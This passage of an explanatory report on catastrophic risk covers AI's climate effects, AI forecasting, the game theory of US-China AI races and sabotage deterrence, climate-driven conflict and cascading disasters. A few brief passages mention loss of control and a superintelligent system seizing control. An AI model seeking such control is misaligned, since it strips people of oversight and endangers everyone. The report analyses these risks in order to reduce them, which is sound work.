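| Added by economic growth (billion tonnes of CO2) | – | 12.8 | 21.2 |
| Added by computing | – | 9.9 | 40.4 |
| Avoided by using AI (implied) | – | 8.3 | 12.3 |
| Total emissions | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Warming | about 3.4°C | about 3.5°C | 4.2°C |

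Ye and colleagues' figures for emissions from computing look too high. They start at 220 million tonnes a year, based on estimates that cover data centres in general and include construction. Xie and colleagues attribute only 20.4 million tonnes to AI data centres in 2024, though they exclude construction. In the industrial revolution scenario, computing alone would emit more in 2100 than all the fuel the world burns today. For that to happen, companies would have to keep building data centres throughout the century while doing little to reduce emissions from the power they use.

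Even without computing, the table would show a net increase in emissions, because economic growth adds more than AI tools avoid in both futures. To break even in the model, AI would have to cut the carbon intensity of the whole economy by around 28% in the milder future and 90% in the faster one. Ye and colleagues compare the 90% cut to moving from Pakistan's carbon intensity to Sweden's.

They disagree with the IEA partly because they look further ahead. The savings approach a ceiling because buildings and engines waste a limited amount of energy, while growth compounds. An extra 0.3 percentage points a year makes an economy about 25% larger after 75 years. The model also ties emissions to the amount of capital, whereas the IEA expects AI to expand services that use little energy.

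Ye and colleagues also assume that emissions will rise far above today's level even without extra AI. But Evans's *IEA* (2026) reports that the International Energy Agency now thinks carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025. The agency's November outlook gives warming of about 2.5°C by 2100 if governments carry out the policies they have firmly developed, and 2.9°C if they stop at those already in force, according to Down To Earth's *COP31* (2026). Ye and colleagues' baseline is about half a degree above the higher figure. If the world's energy is already becoming cleaner, each dollar of AI-driven growth will add less carbon dioxide than they assume.

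The two largely agree on policy. The IEA finds that energy policy and technology affect demand much more than AI-driven growth does. In Ye and colleagues' model, climate damage cancels between a fifth and a quarter of AI's economic gains when policy is weak, but less than 4% with the best carbon tax. That tax also makes AI a better investment, because companies lose less of their future income to climate damage.

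### Where the net effect changes sign

Suppose, using the IEA's figures for 2035, that data centres emit 350 million tonnes, full use of existing AI tools would save 1,400 million tonnes, and emissions from fuel would otherwise stay near 35 billion tonnes. If AI-driven growth also raised energy demand by 1%, and emissions rose in proportion, that would add another 350 million tonnes. AI would then add 700 million tonnes in total before any savings.

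If people achieve 40% of the possible savings, they avoid 560 million tonnes and AI makes climate change slightly worse, by 140 million tonnes a year. If they achieve 60%, they avoid 840 million and AI helps by the same amount. Changing only the assumption about adoption reverses the answer. The adoption needed to break even depends on the effect of growth:

| Extra energy demand from growth | Share of possible savings needed to break even |
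|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 2% | 75% |
| 3% | 100% |
| 4% | Impossible with existing tools |

The first row shows why AI looks so good in studies that leave out growth. The calculation overstates AI's net emissions by attributing everything data centres do to AI and ignoring any new inventions, but understates them by leaving out chip manufacturing and any rebound. Across the table, the net effect ranges from a 3% cut in the world's fuel emissions to a 5% increase.

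### Better forecasts and earlier warnings

AI can also reduce the harm that a given amount of warming does. The best measurements of this benefit come from weather forecasting. Conventional forecasts solve equations for the physics of the atmosphere on a supercomputer. Google DeepMind trained a program called GraphCast on about four decades of past weather, and it produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute. In 2023 Lam and colleagues reported in *Science* that GraphCast was more accurate than the leading European physics-based model on 90% of 1,380 measures. The European forecasting centre has run its own AI model alongside its conventional one since 2025.

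In a disaster, a forecast's accuracy on the worst days matters more than its average accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that the conventional European model still forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than leading AI models did. AI models are trained on past weather, and a warmer climate will produce weather that is not in the records. For now, that is a strong reason to keep both kinds of model.

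The evidence of a benefit is clearer for flood forecasting. Google's Flood Hub forecasts river floods up to five days ahead in more than 80 countries, according to Stern and colleagues. Nearing and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that Flood Hub's five-day forecasts of extreme floods were about as reliable as same-day estimates from the main existing global system. The test covered rivers without gauges, which are common in poor countries, so the gain is largest where people previously had the least warning.

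Five more days' notice can save lives, but only if the warning reaches people and they have somewhere to go. A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh, and a severe one in 2007 killed about 3,400. Forecasts had improved by then, and the country had also built shelters and trained volunteers to spread warnings. Stern and colleagues suggest that flood alerts let people avoid $50 billion in damage a year, but property is harder to protect than lives because a family can't move its house or rice field in five days.

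Ye and colleagues assume in their model that adaptation using AI could eventually cut the economic damage of 3°C of warming from 3.12% of output to 1.81%, with half of that reduction achieved by 2050. Nobody has measured a benefit that large. Adaptation removes about 42% of the loss caused by AI's extra warming in their milder scenario, but only about 10% in the industrial revolution scenario, because damage rises faster than temperature.

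### Reflecting sunlight

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting a little more sunlight, most likely with fine particles that aircraft spray into the stratosphere. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 had a similar effect, cooling the world by about half a degree for a year or two. No other known method could cool the world so quickly. But solar geoengineering would leave the carbon dioxide in the air and could change rainfall. If spraying stopped suddenly while carbon dioxide was still high, most of the suppressed warming would return within a decade or two.

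AI could help researchers compare spraying plans. A full climate simulation takes weeks, but a program trained on earlier simulations can give approximate answers in seconds, which would let researchers test thousands of spraying patterns. Governments could use AI to search satellite data for spraying that another state had not declared, or to estimate whether spraying had made a particular drought more likely. That estimate could matter a lot, because a country with failed harvests might blame whoever was spraying.

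The hardest problem is political. States would have to agree on who chooses the temperature and trust the same program to assign blame, though each might prefer its own. More precise predictions could make agreement less likely if they gave one government the confidence to start alone.

### Could AI change the chance of extreme warming?

Raising or lowering annual emissions by a few per cent would hardly change this century's warming. If AI tools avoided 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide every year from 2035 to 2100, the 91 billion tonnes avoided would prevent just under 0.05°C of warming, at roughly 0.1°C for every 200 billion tonnes. The top of Stern and colleagues' range would prevent just under 0.2°C. Either reduction would be worth having, but much smaller than the uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide.

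Very fast growth is the only effect in these studies that could make extreme warming noticeably more likely. The extra 0.8°C in Ye and colleagues' industrial revolution scenario takes the world past 4°C, and warming would go well beyond that if the climate is more sensitive than they assume. But their scenario assumes that AI more than doubles economic growth, that governments hardly act, and that cutting emissions gets no cheaper as AI improves. Amodei expects the cost of cutting emissions to fall steeply, and if AI can transform the rest of the economy, it would be surprising if it did little for batteries or nuclear reactors. Cheap clean power would not close existing coal plants by itself, though, and richer people might use the new energy on top of the old.

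The richer world in that scenario could also afford to act on climate change. With weak climate policy, AI's extra warming does as much harm as a permanent 23% cut in people's consumption, even after they adapt. The best carbon tax would reduce that loss to about 1%.

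## Does the AI race make war between great powers more likely?

If China or the United States came to believe that AI was about to give the other an overwhelming advantage, it might attack while it still could. Most of this worry concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as the most capable people, and the superintelligence that might follow. Either technology might give one state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all other states.

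### Why a shift in power can cause war

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that know roughly how it would end should both prefer a settlement. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon explained that they may still fight if the balance of power is about to change, because the rising state cannot bind itself to keep its promises once it is stronger.

Suppose two equally strong states are dividing benefits worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war and taking everything, but would lose 20 by fighting, whatever the outcome. Fighting is worth 30 to each (half of 100, minus 20), so both do better with any peaceful split that gives each more than 30. Now suppose one of them is about to build AI that would guarantee victory in any later war. It can promise to leave its rival 40, but once it has the AI, nothing forces it to keep that promise. If the rival expects to end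 up with nothing, it does better by fighting now. The state building the AI also does worse than it would have in peace, because it would have kept 60 if its rival could have trusted the promise.

The result depends heavily on what the weaker state believes. If it sees only a 30% chance that the AI will be decisive, and expects an even split otherwise, waiting is worth 35 and it doesn't attack. The result also depends on how destructive the war would be. Between nuclear-armed states, the losses from war might be 60 instead of 20, which makes fighting worth −10. The weaker state would then attack only if it thought being dominated was even worse.

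*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that states have sometimes started preventive wars because they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage. Many historians think German leaders accepted war in 1914 partly because they expected Russia to become too strong within a few years. But the United States did not attack the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Neither superpower attacked China's nuclear programme in the 1960s, though both considered it.

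### What a government would have to believe

Before attacking a rival's AI programme, a government would need to accept several claims:

1. The rival can build decisive AI soon.
2. The rival would use it to dominate others, whatever it promises now.
3. There is no safer way to keep up, such as copying or stealing the AI.
4. An attack would stop the programme, or delay it for long enough to matter.
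5. The likely retaliation would be less bad than domination.

Many leaders doubt the first claim. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as they have no experience of it. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, note in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence. The researchers also expect China to follow American progress closely, so this scepticism could fade quickly.

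The second claim is easier to believe. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia, for example. The third claim was doubtful in 2025, when *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* (Wildeford and Delaney, 2025) estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States and could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to.

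The last two claims are the hardest to accept when the rival has nuclear weapons. Data centres can be rebuilt, and a missile strike on one could lead to nuclear war. Still, the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think leaders might take such a risk again.

A government with an even chance of accepting each of the five claims, independently of the others, would accept all five only about 3% of the time. But the claims are linked. If AI systems in one country visibly began designing much better successors without human help, leaders elsewhere might accept the first three within weeks.

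In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios in which such pressures might lead to war, and judged the probability low in absolute terms. They thought a state was more likely to start a war to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. That seems plausible, because a state that already had AGI would be more certain of its value and might expect to win more easily.

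War could also start because both sides expect to win. Governments can count a rival's missiles and aircraft, but they have no reliable way to measure how much AI adds to its strength. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that cyberattacks had already compromised its forces. All of this could happen even if nobody builds superintelligence or believes that anyone will.

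### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that if a great power tried to turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance, a rival would threaten to sabotage the project, and that because each side could do this to the other, neither would dare to seek dominance. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could destroy it in return.

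A state would begin with covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run. If that failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres, and finally to threats against other targets. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is feasible because the strongest models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to hide easily underground, and because most AI companies have lax security.

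Nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation, so a state needs weapons that survive a first strike and must know who attacked it. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) requires neither, because a state disrupts a rival's AI project before it is finished. To make this arrangement more stable, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states tell each other in advance what would provoke them, build data centres far from cities and allow some inspection.

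Critics doubt that states could agree on what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks proposes a limit at the point where thousands of AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replies in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this limit leaves almost no margin for error, and that developers could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. Coding agents already do much of the engineering at AI companies, so there is no sharp line between helping researchers and replacing them.

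Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise limit. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack without saying how devastating it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also cite projections that automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react. The comparison with the power grid is only partly convincing, because outsiders might not notice that a company had stopped needing its researchers, whereas everyone would notice a national blackout.

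*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) examines that difficulty. A government that saw a rival stockpiling chips might mistake a national cloud-computing project for a bid for dominance and attack for no reason. It might also miss a real breakthrough, because better algorithms leave little for satellites to photograph. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that had cost far less than its American competitors. Inspections would help, but MIRI finds the reasoning circular. States are supposed to gain the right to inspect by threatening sabotage, yet they need to see inside a project to know when to make that threat.

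It is also unclear how much damage sabotage would do. Stuxnet, the software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis had seen, sabotage slowed both countries' AI projects but never stopped them. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a co-author of an earlier RAND critique, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that delay is still useful. They argue that a state that had to protect its project against sabotage would have less to spend on research. If it ignored repeated warnings, they add, others would learn how determined it was.

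The most serious objection is that sabotage could lead to the war it is supposed to prevent. The US government announced in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney point out that such a threat could deter the saboteur instead of the AI developer. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) worry that covert sabotage could stop working as AI companies improved their security. A state that wanted to keep its threat credible might then have only missiles left, and might fire them at a data centre because of a mistaken intelligence report.

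Hendrycks and Khoja say these risks come from the race itself, and that agreed warnings and inspections can only reduce them because rational states would attack sooner or later anyway. This reply works if governments already see a rival's superintelligence project as a threat to their survival. But Wildeford and Delaney think governments still see AI training as ordinary business, in which case persuading them to treat it as something close to an act of war could create the danger of an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could not determine whether a race or deterrence by sabotage carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation.

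### When racing stays rational

An AI race makes a war over AI more likely because it brings forward the moment when one state seems about to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that the risk of a disaster that would ruin every state may not make them slow down.

Tan's model has two identical players, each deciding whether to deploy AGI first. If the AGI is safe, which has probability *π*, it is worth *V*, and the second player gets a share *S* of that value. If it is unsafe, both players suffer a loss *D*. Deploying costs *I*. The expected payoffs are:

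first = (1 − *S*) × *π* × *V* − (1 − *π*) × *D* − *I*

second = *S* × *π* × *V* − (1 − *π*) × *D*

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − *π*) × *D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player subtracts one line from the other to see whether it is better to be first. The size of the disaster therefore has no effect on the choice between leading and following.

The table applies Tan's formulas to a winner-take-all prize of 100, a 70% chance that the AGI is safe, and a cost of 10. If both sides race, each has an even chance of being first. If neither races, both get zero.

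| Loss to each side in a disaster | You race alone | Both race | Only your rival races | Neither races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 0 | −30 | 0 |
| 300 | −30 | −60 | −90 | 0 |
| 3,000 | −840 | −870 | −900 | 0 |

If your rival is going to race, racing too leaves you 30 better off in every row of the table. This is why Tan thinks fear of catastrophe won't stop a race that has begun. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that doesn't strike first is safe as long as its rival doesn't strike either, so the prospect of a more destructive war makes striking first less attractive.

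But if your rival holds back, racing is better for you only in the top row. In the other two rows, mutual restraint is stable because neither side gains by abandoning it alone. Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a similar result in a RAND model of the earlier decision whether to start racing. According to Tan, they found that restraint could last if the harm from a disaster exceeded the advantage of being first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding shared risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

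Tan's result also holds only if the chance of disaster is the same whether you lead or follow. Suppose that both sides do less safety work when they race, and that this raises the chance of disaster from 30% to 35%. With a loss of 3,000, joining the race is then worth about −1,023, against −900 for holding back. Joining is the better choice only if the loss is below 550, so a rise of five percentage points is enough to make the choice depend on the size of the disaster again.

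The race gets worse if a government thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. If it thinks the chance of disaster would be five percentage points lower, and a disaster counts as a loss of 3,000, being first is worth an extra 150. Tan calls this a saviour premium. The governments most afraid of a disaster may then have the strongest reason to hurry. Both rivals may believe their own AGI is safer, though at most one of them can be right.

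Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first accept what supporters of racing usually assume, that AGI is feasible soon and would bring a decisive advantage. On those assumptions, they give each side 4 points for racing alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 for being the only one to hold back. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other side does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. They then lower the score for both sides racing from 2 to 1, because a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including preventive war and loss of control. They also lower the score for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a small lead may not bring dominance and a large one may be impossible to keep.

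With the revised numbers, racing alone is no better than mutual restraint. But racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Their conclusion therefore also depends on the claim that a state's choice affects its rival's. If racing made the rival certain to race too, it would be worth 1 point. Holding back would be worth 3 times the chance that the rival also held back, so it would be the better choice if that chance were above one in three. They warn against reading much into the exact numbers, but it still follows that a government should worry less about whether its rival is racing today than about how the rival would respond to the government's decision.

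Rendall and colleagues assume that AGI could arrive within a few decades or sooner. They argue, without a formal model, that a state that races risks being overtaken, provoking a war and losing control of its own AI. They doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, because it doesn't talk or act in public as though it were, and neither China nor the United States has the secrecy or technology controls of the early nuclear arms race. If they are right, the two countries are closer to the situation in which restraint can last than to the one Tan describes. But public behaviour is imperfect evidence, because a state that feared sabotage would have good reason to hide that it was racing.

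### Could a lead in AI keep the peace?

One assumption behind preventive war, that AI would cancel out nuclear deterrence, may be wrong. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that AI would not do this, because an attacker could never test a disarming strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver its weapons. If he is right, even a state with an enormous lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, so the rival would have less reason to attack early.

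The other doubtful assumption is that a lead in AI would turn into military power almost at once. Even if an AI program designed a better drone overnight, factories would still need time to build 100,000 of them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Ding and Dafoe, who looked at earlier technologies with many uses and thought AI advances were unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. If the advantage builds over many years, the state that is behind has time to copy it or find countermeasures, and may never come to see attack as its last chance.

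These are strong reasons to expect peace if leaders accept them. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. A government could start a war because it wrongly believed that AI had made a disarming strike possible.

A large and obvious lead might also deter war, because a state that knows it would lose has little reason to fight. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race to build such a lead, use part of it to make AI safe, and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would not attack before the United States succeeded and would accept American terms afterwards. A secure lead may well keep the peace, but the risk of preventive war is highest while a state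 is still building one. If an alliance held the lead, its members could restrain one another, though China might not find that much more reassuring.

Experts also disagree about whether a fast race would be more dangerous than a slow one. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period when nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, so she thinks a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, replies that speed makes companies and governments cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on the race being both fast and open, but competition gives each side a reason to hide its progress.

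### Chips and Taiwan

So far the United States and China have competed over AI mostly through trade restrictions. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and China has limited exports of metals that chipmakers need. But the US government later allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that the United States is not fully committed to a race.

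Chip controls could make war less likely if they slow the race and leave more time for safety work and diplomacy. They could also make it more likely by convincing Chinese leaders that their country will fall further behind every year. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 after an American embargo cut off most of its oil, partly because its leaders expected to grow weaker if they waited. China's position is far less desperate, since it has its own chip industry and still produces strong models. The comparison would be closer if the controls tightened while Chinese leaders thought AI was about to become decisive.

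Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island as its own territory. The United States and China have both depended on Taiwan's factories, which a war would probably wreck, so both have had a reason to avoid one. Export controls weaken China's reason, because the fewer of these chips it can buy, the less it loses if the factories stop. The United States would still lose as much as before. China could then see a blockade of the island as a way to slow American AI without striking the United States.

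MIRI's proposed improvement on MAIM could increase the pressure on Taiwan. It would set limits much earlier, on advanced chipmaking or on the concentration of computing power in large data centres, because outsiders can see these more easily than progress in research. But many of the most important chip factories are in Taiwan, so a state that wanted to use force to uphold a limit on chipmaking might target them.

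Over the next few years, the AI race probably raises the risk of war most over Taiwan. A war there could start for older reasons, and the AI race would make it more likely if leaders believed that the island's chips made it more worth fighting for. A preventive attack on American or Chinese data centres would require leaders to accept many more assumptions, which they do not yet seem to accept.

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement did not address the AI race. To weaken the motive for preventive war, the two governments would have to discuss which AI projects each would find threatening and how each could check what the other was building. Without such checks, a promise not to automate AI research would be as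 hard to trust as a promise not to exploit the results.

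## How one disaster could set off another

In March 2020 the United States and Russia paused inspections of each other's nuclear forces because of COVID-19. These routine inspections had given each side direct knowledge of the other's weapons. By the time travel was safe again, relations had broken down over Ukraine, and the inspections never resumed. Separate estimates of the danger from pandemics and from nuclear war will miss effects like this.

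### Three ways in which dangers combine

In the summer of 2010, heat and drought destroyed about a third of Russia's grain harvest, and the government banned wheat exports to protect domestic supply. According to *Directions for Research on Climate and Conflict* (Mach, Adger and colleagues, 2020), bad weather and export bans in major grain-producing countries made world food prices spike that year, which destabilised importers in the Middle East and North Africa. Within months, protesters had overthrown the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt. They were also angry about unemployment, corruption and police violence, so nobody can say whether they would have revolted without the bad harvest.

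Two disasters can also happen together because they share a cause, even if neither triggers the other. Countries that import maize rely on one exporter having a good year when another has a bad one. If each of the four largest exporters had a 10% chance of a serious loss each year, and the losses were independent, all four would fail together about once in 10,000 years. But the losses are not independent, because a hotter climate affects all four exporters at once. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites a model in which the yearly chance of losing more than a tenth of the harvest across the top four maize regions is 7% with 2°C of warming and 86% with 4°C. Plant breeders might lower those figures by developing more heat-tolerant maize.

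Finally, one disaster can weaken people's response to another, as the pandemic weakened nuclear inspections. Hurricane Ida cut off power to all of New Orleans in August 2021, and the heat that followed killed more of the city's residents than the wind and water did. Kemp and colleagues use the term *latent risk* for a danger that stays dormant until conditions change. For example, warming that people might cope with in peacetime could prevent them from recovering after a nuclear war.

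These differences call for different remedies. Governments could break a chain like the one in 2010 by agreeing not to ban exports. If every exporter's harvest failed, such an agreement would do little, and only stored grain or other crops would help. Backup generators would have saved lives in New Orleans without making the hurricane or the heat less likely.

### Does a warmer climate cause armed conflict?

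Many of the ways climate change is imagined to lead to global catastrophe involve war, and researchers have studied the link between climate and conflict more closely than most others. *Climate and Conflict* (Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, 2015) combined 55 studies and found that conflict between groups rises by 11.3% with each standard deviation increase in temperature. A place is at least that much hotter than usual in roughly one year in six. *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict*, a 2024 update by the same three economists and a colleague, used a much larger sample and found smaller but still clear effects. Based on the newer result, *Climate change and conflict*, by the original three, reports that the warming expected by 2050 would increase group conflict by 4.9% to 9.8%. These are relative increases, so if a region had a 5% chance of an outbreak of fighting in a given year,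 a 10% increase would raise it to 5.5%.

Other researchers have looked for such an effect and failed to find it. In *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*, Mach, Kraan and colleagues (2019) brought together 11 experts who had reached different conclusions, to find out where they agreed. They included Burke and James Fearon, whose theory explains why a shift in power can lead to war. Each expert was interviewed for six to eight hours before a two-day group discussion. Their best estimates of the share of conflict risk that climate had influenced over the past century ranged from 3% to 20%. They ranked climate well below poverty, weak governments, inequality between groups and a recent history of violence, and rated its influence the most uncertain of the 16 causes they considered.

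The experts expected the effect to grow. If societies stayed as rich or poor as they are now, the experts gave, on average, a 13% chance that 2°C of warming would substantially increase the risk of conflict, and a 26% chance that 4°C would. Individual answers for 4°C ranged from 10% to 50%.

Part of the dispute is about method. Comparing hot and cool years in the same place is a good way to isolate the effect of weather. But IGC, an economic research centre, points out that this method assumes people react to decades of warming as they do to one hot year. They may adapt, or repeated bad years may leave them less able to cope. Weather and natural disasters can also either increase or reduce violence. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *The impacts of climate change on violent conflict risk*, describe cases in which good rains helped rebels feed themselves, and in which a natural disaster reduced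 fighting because it hurt the fighters too. They also trace the argument over Syria, where some researchers blamed a drought for the civil war and others rejected that claim after examining it in detail. Recent work suggests that low rainfall was one cause, though others were probably more important.

Nearly all this evidence concerns violence within countries. Xie and colleagues left out wars between states because earlier research suggests that climate is less likely to cause them. Nobody has measured whether warming makes nuclear-armed states more likely to fight. India and Pakistan, which both depend on the Indus river, are the obvious concern. India suspended their water-sharing treaty in April 2025 after an attack in Kashmir, so there the conflict damaged the water agreement, rather than a water shortage causing the conflict. A drought could be more dangerous now that the treaty is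 suspended.

### The cascade argument in *Climate Endgame*

Kemp and colleagues argue that the harm from climate change depends on how fragile societies are as well as on the temperature. Suppose heat and drought ruin harvests in a country with a weak government. The government loses tax revenue just as people need its help, and some move or take up arms. Other countries restrict food exports to protect themselves, which spreads the shortage to places with normal weather. Kemp and colleagues call such a chain a *risk cascade*, and think it could turn even modest warming into a global catastrophe if societies were fragile enough.

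"Climate Endgame", a 2022 paper, illustrates the danger with a map of the world in about 2070. It projects that some two billion people will live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, compared with 30 million today. Many of these places are in states that are already unstable. The map also marks the capitals of nuclear-armed states and the laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens. The overlap is a good reason to study those places, but it is not evidence that heat would cause anyone to lose control of a warhead or a virus.

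The map depends on a high-emissions scenario. In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) call this scenario implausible because it assumes a world that still relies heavily on coal in 2100 and has no climate policy. They think a reasonable high-end scenario would bring 2.1°C to 3.5°C of warming and cost 2% to 15% of the world's output in 2100. They also expect income per person to more than double in most countries by then, and someone who loses 15% of a doubled income is still 70% richer than before.

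They are probably right about emissions, but this weakens the cascade argument less than it seems to. The scenario reaches 2.8°C of warming in about 2070, and the UN now projects the same warming for 2100 under current policies. The map may therefore show conditions about 30 years too early, although the number of people in the hottest places also depends on population growth. Average income is also a poor guide to the risk, because a cascade would start in the countries that are doing worst.

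Kemp and colleagues' *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022) lists five layers where things could go wrong: emissions, the Earth's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies and the way people react. If we assume each layer has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the chance that at least one fails is about 5% (1 − 0.99⁵); at 99.9%, it is 0.5%. This counts failure in any one layer as a catastrophe, but in a cascade several have to fail in turn. If all five had to fail independently, the chance at 99% would be one in 10 billion. The true chance must be somewhere between, since a failure in one layer makes failure in the next more likely, but nobody knows by how much.

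Other critics worry about how people will react to such research. Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022), in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, fear that it could make climate change look unsolvable and discourage action. Burgess and colleagues point out that exaggerated fears of overpopulation contributed to forced sterilisation. These concerns are reasons to publish carefully, but they aren't evidence about how likely a cascade is.

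### A sudden AI catastrophe or an accumulating one

AI might also do its worst damage gradually. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a superintelligent system seizing control, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms weaken institutions until they collapse permanently under a shock they could once have survived.

Kasirzadeh imagines how this might happen in 2040 without any AI system trying to destroy humanity. Convincing fakes have made people distrust the news, governments use AI to watch their citizens, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. They no longer believe officials, which makes it harder to restore order. Regional wars spread because every government is busy at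 home.

The story is a thought experiment, and its trigger is so large that it would be a disaster even for a society that AI had not weakened. To support the accumulative view, researchers would need to find that similar shocks do more lasting damage in places that AI has already weakened. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that today's world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed. The virus reached almost every country within months, but world output was back above its 2019 level by 2021, and the trade and travel that spread the virus also delivered vaccines.

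Still, the distinction changes what governments should watch. To guard against a decisive catastrophe, Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of advanced AI, similar to the control of nuclear materials. Guarding against an accumulative one would require regulators in many fields to share what they see, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system. The accumulative view brings people who fear extinction closer to those who consider such fears a distraction, because disinformation and mass unemployment would then be part of the existential danger. But it is hard to know when ordinary harms have become that serious. Kasirzadeh leaves the thresholds to later work and suggests using computer simulations to look for them.

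### Where AI could link the dangers

AI could connect disasters through shared infrastructure. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) applies the theory of "normal accidents", which holds that small failures in complex, closely linked systems will sometimes interact in ways nobody foresaw. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. That failure did not involve AI, but if hospitals, grid operators and food distributors all came to depend on AI running in the same few data centres, a heatwave that cut the power there could disable all of them while people urgently needed them.

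Relying on the same few models creates a similar problem even when the power stays on. Suppose five health agencies use separate programs to look for outbreaks, and each program has a 5% chance of missing a new disease. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about one in 3 million. If all five use the same model and the same data, the chance is one in 20. Each agency's own chance of missing the disease is still 5%, so none has much reason to notice the change. A shared model could still be the better choice if it were much more accurate, provided at least one agency kept a different method as a check.

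False information could turn a crisis into a war, or stop people from following health advice in an epidemic. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister read an invented news story about an Israeli nuclear threat and responded on Twitter that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too, but no conflict followed. In March 2022 a fake video showed Ukraine's president telling soldiers to surrender, but it was crude and he denied it almost at once. AI now makes better fakes, though leaders and journalists have also learned to expect them. A fake would probably be most dangerous in the first hour of a crisis, before anyone had time to check it.

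Cyberattacks can hit a society that is already dealing with another crisis. In March 2020, one shut down the computers of the university hospital in Brno, which ran a major Czech COVID-19 testing laboratory, and doctors had to postpone operations. In February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, Russian hackers disabled a satellite network that the Ukrainian army used, which also caused operators in Germany to lose remote contact with thousands of wind turbines. Such side effects could be much worse in a standoff between nuclear powers. Some American satellites serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so an attack meant to hinder conventional forces could look like preparation for a nuclear strike. AI can help attackers find weaknesses in software faster, but it also helps defenders find and fix them.

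### An invented example with food shocks

The following numbers are made up, but they show how much a link between two dangers can matter. Suppose that a severe food shock occurs in one year in ten, and that it raises the yearly chance of nuclear war from 0.2% to 1%. The average is then:

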